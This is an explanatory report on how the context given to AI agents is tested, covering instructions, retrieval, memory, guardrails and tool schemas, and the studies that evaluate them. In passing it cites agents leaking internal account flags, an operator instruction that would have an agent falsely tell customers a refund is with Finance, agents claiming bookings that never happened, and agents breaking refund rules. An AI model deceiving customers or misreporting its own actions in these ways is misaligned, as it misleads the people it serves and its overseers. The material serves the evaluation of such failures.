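# Evaluating the context of AI agents: how instructions, retrieved documents, memory, guardrails and tool schemas are tested

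## What an AI agent is given to work with, and what makes it good or bad

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) together with software that carries out the actions the model chooses. It can answer questions like a chatbot, but it can also look up an order, edit a file or pay out money. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

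Apart from what it learned in training, the model's only source of information about its task is the context, which is the text it receives before it produces each output. This text usually comes from several sources. A developer writes the standing instructions, a search program adds documents, another program retrieves notes from earlier conversations, and an outside company may supply the description of a tool. When the agent refunds the wrong order, the cause may lie in the model or in any of these texts, and a test of the whole agent detects the failure without identifying its cause.

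### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing the system's instructions, the list of available tools, any standing instructions from the developer and the user, a short description of the working environment, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final reply or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final reply.

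So the context grows with every step, and an early error remains there for all the later ones. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Every model also has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can handle at once. Codex stays within this limit through compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. In a conversation about a refund, the lost detail might be that the customer never proved their identity.

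### Five components of a refund agent

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. Its instructions, the standing text on how it should behave, require it to verify the customer, confirm that the order is eligible, refund unused goods within 30 days of delivery, and pass all other requests to a person.

The agent also receives retrieved documents, which are passages that a search program fetches from an outside collection for the task. Such a program often converts the question and the shop's help pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, picks the pages closest to the question, and adds them to the context. In this example, it finds the page on returns. The agent also has a memory, which is information saved from earlier interactions for later use. Here, it includes a note that the shop once refunded this customer in full.

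A guardrail is a rule or separate check that should stop unsafe or unauthorised inputs, outputs or actions. This one requires a person's approval for refunds above $100. Finally, the agent has a tool, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`. The model sees the tool's schema (its name, a description and a definition of each parameter) but not the program behind it. Many agents get further tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling outside tools. The provider of such a tool writes its schema, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation.

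Suppose a customer wants to return unopened headphones that cost $80 and arrived 12 days ago. The model verifies the customer, requests and reads the order record, checks eligibility, and calls `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, 80. The guardrail allows the call, and the payment system returns a confirmation. The confirmation is added to the context, and the model then writes its reply.

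Each component can spoil this in its own way. The faults below are invented, but they are ordinary ones.

| Component | Fault | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The 30-day rule omits its starting point, the day of delivery | The agent counts from the day of the order and refuses a customer who qualifies |
| Retrieved documents | The search returns last year's page, with a 60-day limit | The agent refunds goods on day 45 |
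| Memory | The note records a full refund but not the reason, a lost parcel | The agent refunds worn shoes because this customer "gets full refunds" |
| Guardrail | The check compares each payment with $100 and ignores the total for the order | The agent pays out $180 as two refunds of $90, and nobody approves either |
| Tool schema | The definition of `amount` omits the unit, which is cents | The agent passes 80 and the customer receives 80 cents |

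Researchers divide the context in slightly different ways. In *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025) write it as C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), where each c is one part and A is the procedure that selects, formats and joins them. The parts are instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The state and the request change with each use, so testers vary them across test cases. The scheme has no separate symbol for guardrails. A guardrail written as a rule in the prompt counts as part of the instructions, while a check in the surrounding software is not part of C.

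### Rules in the prompt and checks outside the model

The shop could write its $100 limit as a sentence in the prompt, which the model reads along with everything else and usually, but not always, follows. The shop could also put the limit in the harness, which checks the amount against the limit before any money moves. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar arrangement in which the model may still decide that an action is needed, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. If the model makes a mistake, the result is then a blocked request instead of a payment.

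Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. One of the shop's rules allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one scenario, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its system prompt but tried to send the money to PayPal.

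The researchers then added an external check. A developer writes the rules in a formal language, and before each tool call runs, a solver checks whether adding it to the record so far would break a rule. If so, the model has to generate another call. Conformance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

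Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow written rules more closely, so the lower figures may become outdated. The 100% follows from the design of the check and should hold for any model, but it covers only the rules that somebody has formalised. The guardrail in the table above would also score 100% against its own rule while letting $180 leave the shop in two payments of $90. An external check is also limited in which tools it covers. The sandbox in Codex confines only the built-in tool for running commands, and Bolin says that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails.

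### What makes a component good

An evaluator can check any component for six qualities. A component is accurate if its statements are true, complete if it contains what the task requires, and relevant if it contains little else. It is consistent if it agrees with the other components, and current if it is still true today. It is safe if it neither directs the agent towards harm or deception nor lets an outsider do so.

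Incomplete text is easy to overlook because nothing in it is wrong. In a conversation reproduced in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the refund policy required the agent to email its supervisor about doubtful customers but didn't give the supervisor's address. The agent began drafting the escalation email anyway. It reminded itself not to reveal the internal flags on the customer's account, then sent the customer a message that disclosed them, including a note of concerns about past refunds. One conversation does not establish that the missing address caused the leak. Testing that would require running the case again with the address supplied.

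Consistency has to be judged across components together. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains a task in which the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue one. The request is clear and the tools may all work, but an agent that does as asked will confirm a credit that does not exist. In another task, which concerns safety, the operator tells the agent never to say that a refund was denied and to say instead that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. An agent that follows this instruction deceives the customer, so a score for obedience would reward the deception.

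Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, proposes a more formal list of seven criteria, each scored from 0 to 10: role clarity, guardrail coverage, instruction consistency, tool schema quality, grounding sufficiency (enough evidence for the claims the agent must make), injection hardening (separation of trusted instructions from untrusted text) and token efficiency. Memory has no separate criterion. By default, the overall score is the plain average of the seven, which is risky for a safety check because a context that scores zero for tool schema quality and 10 on everything else still averages 8.6.

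### True text that does harm

A text can pass an accuracy check and still make the agent worse. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults that arise from memory, includes a customer-service agent with memories of full refunds for lost packages. The agent also offers full refunds to customers who signed for their goods, which the return policy doesn't allow. The memories may all be true, but the agent does harm by applying them to the wrong case.

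Irrelevant text does harm that is harder to notice. Breunig (2025), in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, cites an experiment in which a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed a query when it received all 46 available tools and succeeded when it received 19, although the longer list fitted within its context window. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that length itself lowers performance, even when the model has retrieved the right passage. Anthropic attributes such losses partly to the design of the models, in which every token can interact with every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. It also notes that models are trained on fewer long sequences than short ones. Performance declines gradually, and less in some models than in others.

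These problems gave currency to the term "context engineering", the work of choosing and maintaining what the model reads. In June 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, said that he preferred it to "prompt engineering", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took it up. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, collected both posts and guessed that the term would last. Breunig published four types of context failure in the same month, and repeated them almost unchanged in Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*:

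- Poisoning: an error enters the context and the model keeps returning to it, as when a Gemini agent playing Pokémon pursued impossible goals.
- Distraction: the context grows so long that the model leans on it and neglects what it learned in training.
- Confusion: superfluous material lowers the quality of the output.
- Clash: parts of the context conflict with one another.

Only poisoning requires a false statement. Distraction and confusion can occur even when every sentence is true, and two instructions can clash even if neither states a fact.

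### Ways to inspect a component

Static inspection means examining a component's text without running the agent. The inspector can be a person, a program with fixed rules, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another system's output or behaviour and makes errors of its own. Static inspection takes little effort and catches many problems. For example, the sample tool list in Bolin's post contains a weather tool named `get-forecast`. Its description reads "Get weather alerts for a US state", and its required parameters are a latitude and a longitude. Anyone who reads the name, description and parameters together will notice that they do not match, but reading them does not show whether a model would call the tool wrongly.

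A component test runs one component by itself and compares its output with a known correct answer. The shop could put 200 customer questions to its search program and count how often the right policy page comes back. It could also send the guardrail a batch of proposed refunds and count the forbidden ones it lets through and the legitimate ones it stops. This shows that the component works, but not that the model uses its output well. Instructions and tool schemas produce nothing without a model to read them, so they are poorly suited to this kind of test.

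For those, and for any question about consequences, the tester needs a substitution test: change one component, hold the model, the tasks and everything else fixed, and measure the change in the agent's results. With S for end-to-end success, the share of whole tasks the agent completes correctly,

effect = S(changed component) − S(original component).

If the refund agent completes 70 of 100 tasks with the original tool schema and 78 once the schema states the unit of `amount`, the effect is +8 percentage points. But an agent's results vary from run to run. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. If each refund task ran once with each schema and the runs were independent, the standard error of the 8-point difference would be about 6 points. Chance could easily account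 for the gain, so testers repeat the runs.

The result also applies only to the combination of parts that was tested. Replacing a bad policy page may have no effect because the instructions already contain the right rule. The page is still bad, and it will matter if someone cuts that rule from the instructions.

Bousetouane compared static scores of agents' contexts with scores of the agents' behaviour, using LLM judges for both. The study kept the model fixed (GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8) and varied the context over 300 test conversations of 25 turns each, in customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting.

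| Context | Context score | Behaviour score | Critical failures per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor: vague role, weak tool guidance, few guardrails | 4.37 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Structured: clear role, typed tools, supporting documents | 8.08 | 5.49 | 1.33 |
| Hardened: the same plus refusal, approval and escalation rules | 8.68 | 5.16 | 1.56 |

Moving from the poor to the structured context produced a large improvement, as expected. Hardening the context raised its score further, but the agent behaved slightly worse. Bousetouane suggests that the added rules made it more cautious, which is plausible, but the gap is small and the means come without error margins. Bousetouane also reports that each criterion correlates with the behaviour it should affect, and that the strongest correlation is between grounding and resistance to invented facts (r = 0.63). I am wary of attributing this to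 grounding, because the poor context was worse on all seven criteria at once, so almost any of them would correlate with almost any kind of good conduct. Isolating the effect of the supporting documents would require changing them alone. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the scoring tool.

Finally, a trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent read, decided and did. OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends traces over evaluation of outputs alone because they help to explain why an agent succeeded or failed. In the refund case, a trace shows which policy page the agent retrieved, whether it checked eligibility, and what number it entered in `amount`. A trace shows the order of events more clearly than their causes. If the agent read an old page and then paid a refund it should have refused, the old page is the likely cause, but it takes a substitution test with the current page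 to confirm that.

### Right answers from faulty parts

The refund agent's last message can mislead, although reading it would be the simplest test. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent therefore checks the database for a processed refund. It also looks in the trace for an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation to the customer, and uses an LLM judge to assess tone and clarity.

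An agent can make a mistake and still produce the correct outcome. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk whose `issue_refund` tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as a real payment system would. If a full-price order qualifies for a refund, an agent that skips the check still pays the right amount and sends the right reply. Mohammadi copied runs that were correct by construction and inserted one fault into each copy. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the reply stayed identical to the original. A small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged the runs. When it was given only the request and the reply, it flagged these 200 runs no more often than the clean runs they came from. When it was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of 100 clean runs. The faults were artificial and came one at a time, so the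 perfect score will not carry over to real agents. A judge given only the request and the reply will still miss such faults in real agents, because neither contains evidence of them.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) found something similar outside simulations when they tested agents that manage cloud computing systems in a production environment at the company MontyCloud. The agents completed their tasks, but the existing tests did not detect departures from policy and from the expected verification steps.

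A faulty component can also go unnoticed because no test case triggers the fault. The shop's agent handles the headphones request correctly even with last year's returns page in its context, because 12 days is within both the old 60-day limit and the current 30-day limit. A thousand test refunds requested within 30 days of delivery would all come out right too, since the fault affects only requests made between day 31 and day 60.

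## Checking instructions by reading them

Reading an agent's instructions can reveal faults that no test case triggers, just as comparing the shop's two returns pages would reveal the outdated limit. The main obstacle is length. A system prompt is the standing text that a vendor or developer puts before every conversation, and in February 2026 the one for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was 1,490 lines long. By line 1,200, a reader may have forgotten a rule on line 150 that contradicts what they are reading.

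*Arbiter* (Mason, March 2026) breaks this reading into small steps and applies them to the system prompts of Claude Code and two rivals with shorter prompts, OpenAI's Codex CLI (298 lines) and Google's Gemini CLI (245 lines). In October 2026, Mason corrected several statements about the study's method but left the measurements unchanged.

### From one long prompt to pairs of blocks

Mason divided the Claude Code prompt into 56 continuous passages, or blocks, and labelled them by hand. The labels record the level at which a block applies, its subject (security or workflow, for example), the topics or tools it governs (its scope), and whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs. If one block of the refund agent's instructions said "always email the customer a summary of the order" and another said "never put order details in an email", both would have email in their scope, with one labelled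 a command and the other a prohibition. The pair could then be flagged as suspicious from the labels alone.

Arbiter then applies five rules to pairs of blocks to find commands that clash with prohibitions, blocks that restate the same constraint, unclear priority between instructions, blocks that depend on another without saying so, and word-for-word duplicates. Checking every block against every block under every rule would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 evaluations. Filters discard pairs that share no scope or whose labels rule out a clash, which leaves between 100 and 200. A simple program checks for unclear priority and duplicates, an LLM checks for restated constraints and unstated dependence, and both are used to check for clashes.

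The result for Claude Code was a list of 21 patterns:

| Pattern | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | One passage demands a tool that another forbids |
| Overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places, each time in different words |
| Unclear priority | 2 | General advice to run tool calls in parallel sits beside a procedure with a fixed order |
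| Hidden dependency | 2 | Plan mode restricts the file-editing tools, while a general policy forbids using the command line for file operations |

Mason reports that a program could find 20 of the 21 patterns by comparing scopes and commands, without any semantic reasoning. That is true only once someone has labelled the passages, because deciding that a passage governs a certain tool, and that it forbids rather than discourages its use, requires understanding the passage. The paper is also inconsistent about which pattern is the exception. The text gives the gap around plan mode, but the full list marks the tension between the demand for brevity and the overhead of keeping a task list. Mason labelled the patterns alone, so nobody can say how many conflicts the method misses.

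### The TodoWrite contradiction

Claude Code keeps its task list with a tool called TodoWrite. The general part of the prompt tells the agent to use it "VERY frequently" and "ALWAYS", but the procedures for committing code and for opening a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) say "NEVER" to use it. All four direct contradictions come from this one conflict, because each of the two passages that require the tool contradicts each of the two that forbid it. A single clause exempting those two procedures from the general rule would remove all four, so the number of conflicting pairs is a poor measure of how much is wrong with a prompt.

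Mason rates the four as critical, defined in the study as structurally guaranteed to cause incorrect behaviour, but the text does not support that. People normally read a specific rule as an exception to a general one, and a model may well do the same. Claude Code would then skip the task list during a commit, and no harm would follow. Mason analysed the text without running the agent.

The explanation of how the conflict arose is more convincing. Mason infers that different teams, or the same team at different times, wrote the general rule and the commit procedure, and that nobody checked one against the other. The 13 overlaps could become conflicts in the same way. Three copies of the rule about reading before editing agree today, but they will differ when someone changes one and forgets the others.

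### Open-ended reading by several models

A rule can detect only the kind of fault it describes. To find other kinds, Mason had a series of LLMs read each prompt and note whatever they found interesting. Each model received the earlier models' findings, with an instruction not to repeat them, and finished by indicating whether another model should read the prompt. Ten models produced 116 findings on Claude Code, two produced 15 on Codex CLI, and three produced 21 on Gemini CLI. The 152 findings cost $0.27 in model charges, excluding one pass by Claude Opus 4.6 that a subscription covered.

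Some of the findings are easy to verify. For example, Gemini CLI's prompt requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call and also limits output to fewer than three lines. An agent that needs several tool calls can't obey both, at least if the limit applies to the whole reply. Other findings are much weaker, such as an empty section heading in the Codex CLI prompt.

No one knows how many of the 152 findings are real. The first version of the paper named two safeguards against invented findings, human review and agreement between models, but the October revision withdraws both. Mason had read the findings but recorded no verdict on any of them. The models could not confirm one another's findings because they had been instructed not to repeat them. That instruction also undermines the claim that different models notice different kinds of problem, since it would also make a single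 model report different problems on each reading. Mason has not run the obvious control, which is to run one model several times under the same instruction, at an estimated cost of less than a dollar.

The number of findings also depends on when the reading stops. Mason ended the Claude Code search after three models in a row advised against another pass, but ended the Codex CLI and Gemini CLI searches after the first model did. Under the second rule, the Claude Code search would have ended with the eighth model and missed the 22 findings from the last two. The low totals for Codex CLI and Gemini CLI may partly reflect the earlier stopping point, so they are poor evidence that those prompts are cleaner.

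### Saved preferences in Gemini CLI

One finding on Gemini CLI shows that even a careful reader can reach a wrong conclusion. The agent had a tool, `save_memory`, for recording lasting facts such as a preferred programming language. Like Codex, Gemini CLI compresses a long history. It produces a summary with fixed fields, which the compression prompt describes as the agent's only memory of the past. None of the fields is reserved for saved memories, so Mason concludes that compression is guaranteed to delete every preference saved with the tool.

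Mason then found that Google had filed a high-priority bug report, issue 16213, about compression entering an infinite loop in the same part of the program. By Mason's account, the patch that Google merged in January 2026 reordered the compression steps and truncated content to fit a token budget. This made compression work, but it added no field for saved memories and did not change how compression handles them. Mason treats the bug report as independent confirmation of the finding, but the confirmation is weak because an infinite loop and a lost preference are different faults.

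Google's documentation is evidence against the word "guaranteed". Gemini CLI's *Memory Tool (save_memory)* explains that the tool appends each fact to GEMINI.md, a file in the user's home directory that the program loads in later sessions. *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* says that the program sends the contents of such files to the model with every prompt. Compressing the conversation does not change the file. *Gemini CLI — Context Compression*, a March 2026 reading of the source code by sam-saffron-jarvis, adds that compression summarises roughly the oldest 70% of the conversation and keeps the rest word for word. The summary has a field for constraints and preferences the user has established.

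A narrower loss remains possible. Gemini CLI's *Manage context and memory* warns that if a user edits GEMINI.md during a session, the agent will not pick up the change immediately and the user has to force a reload. If the same applies to facts saved with `save_memory`, a preference stated early in a long session would survive compression only if the summary included it. This could be tested in one session by saving a preference, forcing a compression, and asking the agent to recall it. Google has since removed `save_memory` in a later commit, *chore: clean up launched memory features*, which has the agent edit its memory files directly.

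Mason mistakenly judged the agent from two prompts, without checking what the surrounding program does with the saved file. An inspector needs to see the fully assembled context and have some knowledge of how the harness rebuilds it after compression. Gemini CLI's `/memory show` command partly helps by printing all the loaded instruction files and saved memories as the model receives them.

### What developers write and what they leave out

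Most instruction files come from ordinary developers, who keep them in their projects under names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public code repositories. Two inspectors sorted the contents of a sample of 332 files into 16 categories. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third inspector settled the rest. Testing procedures appeared in 75.9% of the sampled files, coding guidance in 70.8% and descriptions of the architecture in 68.1%. Security appeared in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%.

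A missing section on security is not always a defect, because the project may enforce its rules elsewhere or have little to protect, but a reviewer who notices the gap can ask about it. *Agents as Software* (2026) also proposes checking whether a prompt states which instructions the agent should trust and when it should request clarification. Arbiter's rules cannot detect these omissions because they compare existing passages.

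The change histories support Mason's account of how contradictions build up. Developers revised 59% to 67% of the files at least once, depending on the agent, and they mostly added text. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions and 32 reworded existing ones; deletions were much rarer. A typical change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, and the median deletion was below 15 words for all three agents in the study. Files that grow this way keep old rules alongside the new ones that were meant to replace them.

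To measure quality automatically, the researchers scored the files with a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length, but the scores barely agreed with a human inspector's judgement (a correlation of 0.19). Files that scored as hard to read often gave the fullest account of the project. GPT-5 did better at sorting the contents, with an F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true labels it found. GPT-5 found 98% of the files with security content, but 40% of the files it flagged for security had none.

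### Smells in skill files

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Its central file is SKILL.md. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) examined 238 SKILL.md files for smells, recurring signs of poor quality that may or may not cause a failure. They began with 133,149 skills from a public marketplace, kept English ones with regular downloads and at least 8,000 stars on their code repository, and drew one skill from each repository.

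Each of the 26 smells is the opposite of a recommendation collected from a set of 29 online guides. For example, the advice to include a validation step becomes the smell "No Validation Step". The smells fall into ten groups, including guidance that is too vague or too rigid, missing verification, missing safeguards, bloated text and unstructured output. Scripts detect five of the smells, such as a body of more than 5,000 words. A small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, checks for the other 21. Its F1 score was 0.78 when compared with two researchers' labels on 53 files.

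Only one of the 238 files was free of smells, and the average file had 10.5. These figures overstate the problem, because 20 of the 26 smells are omissions, and a simple skill may not need what is missing. The most common, found in 94% of the files, is the lack of any text to discourage the agent from skipping steps. A ten-line skill for renaming files has little need for such text, or for a way to track progress or ask a person for feedback. The count mostly measures how far the files depart from advice published online. Some of that advice is contested, and where the guides disagreed, the researchers followed the majority.

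The rates for individual smells are also less certain than an overall F1 of 0.78 suggests. The 53 hand-labelled files were a random sample, so the detector's rates for all 238 should come out close to them. For several smells they do not:

| Smell | Researchers, 53 files | Detector, 238 files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing discourages skipping steps | 98% | 94% |
| Prescribes a rigid series of commands | 60% | 62% |
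| Fails to highlight important warnings | 57% | 81% |
| Lacks a template for the output | 57% | 25% |
| Offers several tools and recommends none | 36% | 8% |

The results in the last row are the most suspicious. The researchers found that smell in 36% of files (19 of 53), but the detector found it in only 8% (19 of 238). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the detector probably misses most cases.

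Hong and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,199 saved versions of the 142 files that had changed since they were created. Once a smell appeared in a file, it usually stayed. The people who wrote the files may not have noticed the smells, or may have noticed no harm from them. Hong and colleagues did not measure whether smells affect agents, and they call that question open.

### Contradictions that never affect behaviour

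The main objection to checking instructions by reading them is that a fault found this way may make no difference when the agent runs. Mason answers that models resolve contradictions without an error message, so the fault persists, and that the agent that resolves a conflict cannot also detect it. The second claim is too strong. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, found that Qwen2.5-32B identified conflicts with nearly 100% accuracy when an instruction contained more than two. In ordinary use, the models tested mostly answered without mentioning the conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged a conflict in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% of cases with five or six. These models are old, but the result suggests that a model can inspect its own instructions if given that job separately.

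The most direct evidence on the objection comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*. They inspected 575 skills with an automated auditor, checked its reports by hand, and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies within the documentation, between documentation and code, or between a skill and its environment. About two thirds of the skills had at least one. For example, a skill for drawing charts named version 6 of a software library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another.

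They then built 49 tasks, each designed to involve one inconsistency, and ran them with the original skill and with a minimally repaired copy. Three models attempted every task three times. The score is the share of programmed checks that the result passed.

| Model | Original skill | Repaired skill | Runs the defect spoiled | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 44 of 147 | 40 of 147 |
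| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.707 | 0.792 | 35 of 147 | 33 of 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.870 | 0.893 | 18 of 147 | 82 of 147 |

So the objection is largely right. The tasks were chosen to expose the defect, and the agents read the skill in 97% of the runs, yet the defect spoiled only 97 of 441 runs, or 22%. The share should be lower in everyday use, where many tasks never involve the faulty passage. It probably also falls as models improve, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the three without any skill, was affected least. But 22% is far too high to dismiss. Deleting every skill with a defect would still be a mistake, because all three models did better with a flawed skill than with none.

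Documentation of behaviour that the code did not implement accounted for 41 of the 97 spoiled runs. When documentation and code described the same behaviour in conflicting ways, the agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look for documented behaviour that is missing from the code before fixing contradictions. The TodoWrite conflict may be harder to recover from, because an agent that makes the wrong choice gets no error to learn from.

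Reading can show that two instructions cannot both be obeyed, that a file refers to a script that does not exist, or that a policy omits an address the agent will need. These are facts about the text, so they hold for every model that receives it. But reading cannot show which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow, how often the conflict will arise, or how much harm it will do. Even a repair that plainly corrects the text needs a test run before anyone relies on it, because reading cannot establish that it will help. In 28 of the 441 comparisons by Fan and colleagues, the agent failed the relevant check with both versions of the skill and scored 0.38 lower on average with the repaired one.

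## Experiments that add, remove or change instructions

A simple substitution test on instructions is to delete the instruction file and run the same tasks again. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this with four programming agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. Files that developers wrote for their own projects raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, and files that the agents generated lowered it slightly. Neither change was statistically significant, but both kinds of file made the agents more expensive to run.

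### With and without an instruction file

SWE-bench, the usual benchmark for programming agents, draws its tasks from popular Python projects, but none of the projects in its 300-task Lite version has an instruction file written by developers. So Gloaguen and colleagues built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, from 12 less popular projects that do have one. They derived 138 tasks from 5,694 pull requests. The agent receives the project as it stood before the change, with a description of the bug or missing feature, and succeeds if its change passes every test. An LLM wrote the task descriptions, and it also wrote tests because few of the pull requests came with suitable ones. The researchers inspected all 138 tasks and loosened the tests in 25 of them, for example where a test required the exact wording of an error message.

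Each agent attempted each task once with no file and once with a file that its own setup command generated. On CTXBENCH, it also attempted each task once with the developers' file. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, generated | CTXBENCH, developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
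| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2 points on CTXBENCH (p = 0.37), while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). Developers' files beat generated ones by about 4 points (p = 0.038); the paper's figure of 7% is the relative gain. This was one of four comparisons, and a standard correction for that would raise the p-value to 0.15, so the evidence is weak. The evidence on cost is much stronger. Generated files raised cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

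Some papers cite an earlier version of this study as evidence of harm. For example, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) states that instruction files "tend to reduce task success", but the study's current figures don't support that claim.

### How large an effect could the study have missed?

They don't rule out a modest benefit either. Four agents and 138 tasks make 552 runs per condition. If about half the runs succeed and all are independent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

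√(0.5 × 0.5/552 + 0.5 × 0.5/552) ≈ 0.030.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, on either side of the estimate. By this calculation, the true effect of the developers' files could be anywhere from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 8.

But the same agent attempted the same task under both conditions, and most tasks come out the same way with or without the file. Only the tasks whose outcome changes are evidence of its effect. If b pairs succeed only with the file and c only without it, the difference in success rate across n pairs is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. If the outcome changed in a fifth of the 552 pairs, the interval would shrink to about ±3.7 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends comparing results item by item for this reason. The published p-values imply an interval of about ±4 points, so the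 original test probably used the pairing already. With that interval, the effect of the developers' files is between roughly one point worse and six points better.

CTXBENCH also contains only 12 projects, a problem that pairing does not solve. If one developer wrote an unusually good file, it may help all four agents on every task from that project. The sample for judging whether developers' files help in general is therefore closer to 12 than to 552, and the real uncertainty is wider than any of these intervals.

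### Why obeying the file did not help

The traces show that agents used the files, so the result can't be explained by agents ignoring them. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file present, they also ran more tests, and searched and read more of the project. This extra work explains much of the cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues cut the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per CTXBENCH task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success.

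Agents with a file also took no fewer steps to reach the code that needed changing, although helping the agent find its way around the project is one of the files' main purposes. Most generated files, and 8 of the 12 developers' files, contain a project overview for this reason. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more steps with a file, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the text was already in its context.

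The likely reason is that the agents could find the same information elsewhere. The researchers tested this by deleting all other documentation from the CTXBENCH projects and running three of the agents again. Generated files then improved performance by an average of 2.7% and outperformed the developers' files. A team with a poorly documented project may therefore get a benefit that did not appear in the main experiment.

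*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) offers a further explanation, which is that agents can fail because of design choices that a guide to the project's conventions would not correct. The study covered 288 runs on three Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times each under three conditions: no file, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of wiki pages that the agent could open when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no file, 55.6% with the full file and 55.6% with the wiki pages, while Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. Khatri inspected the failures that came closest to passing and found no missing fact that a general file could have supplied. In one of them, the task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure.

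Khatri puts the effect on success below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. These bounds deserve little weight, because most tasks passed every time or failed every time, whatever the agent read. In Khatri's own simulation, the experiment detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri's results agree with those of Gloaguen and colleagues, but the two studies are not fully independent because Khatri drew partly on their projects. Khatri also describes their work as a larger study of Claude-family agents, although only one of its four agents ran on a Claude model. This undermines Khatri's suggestion that earlier results conflict because each study tested a different family of agents.

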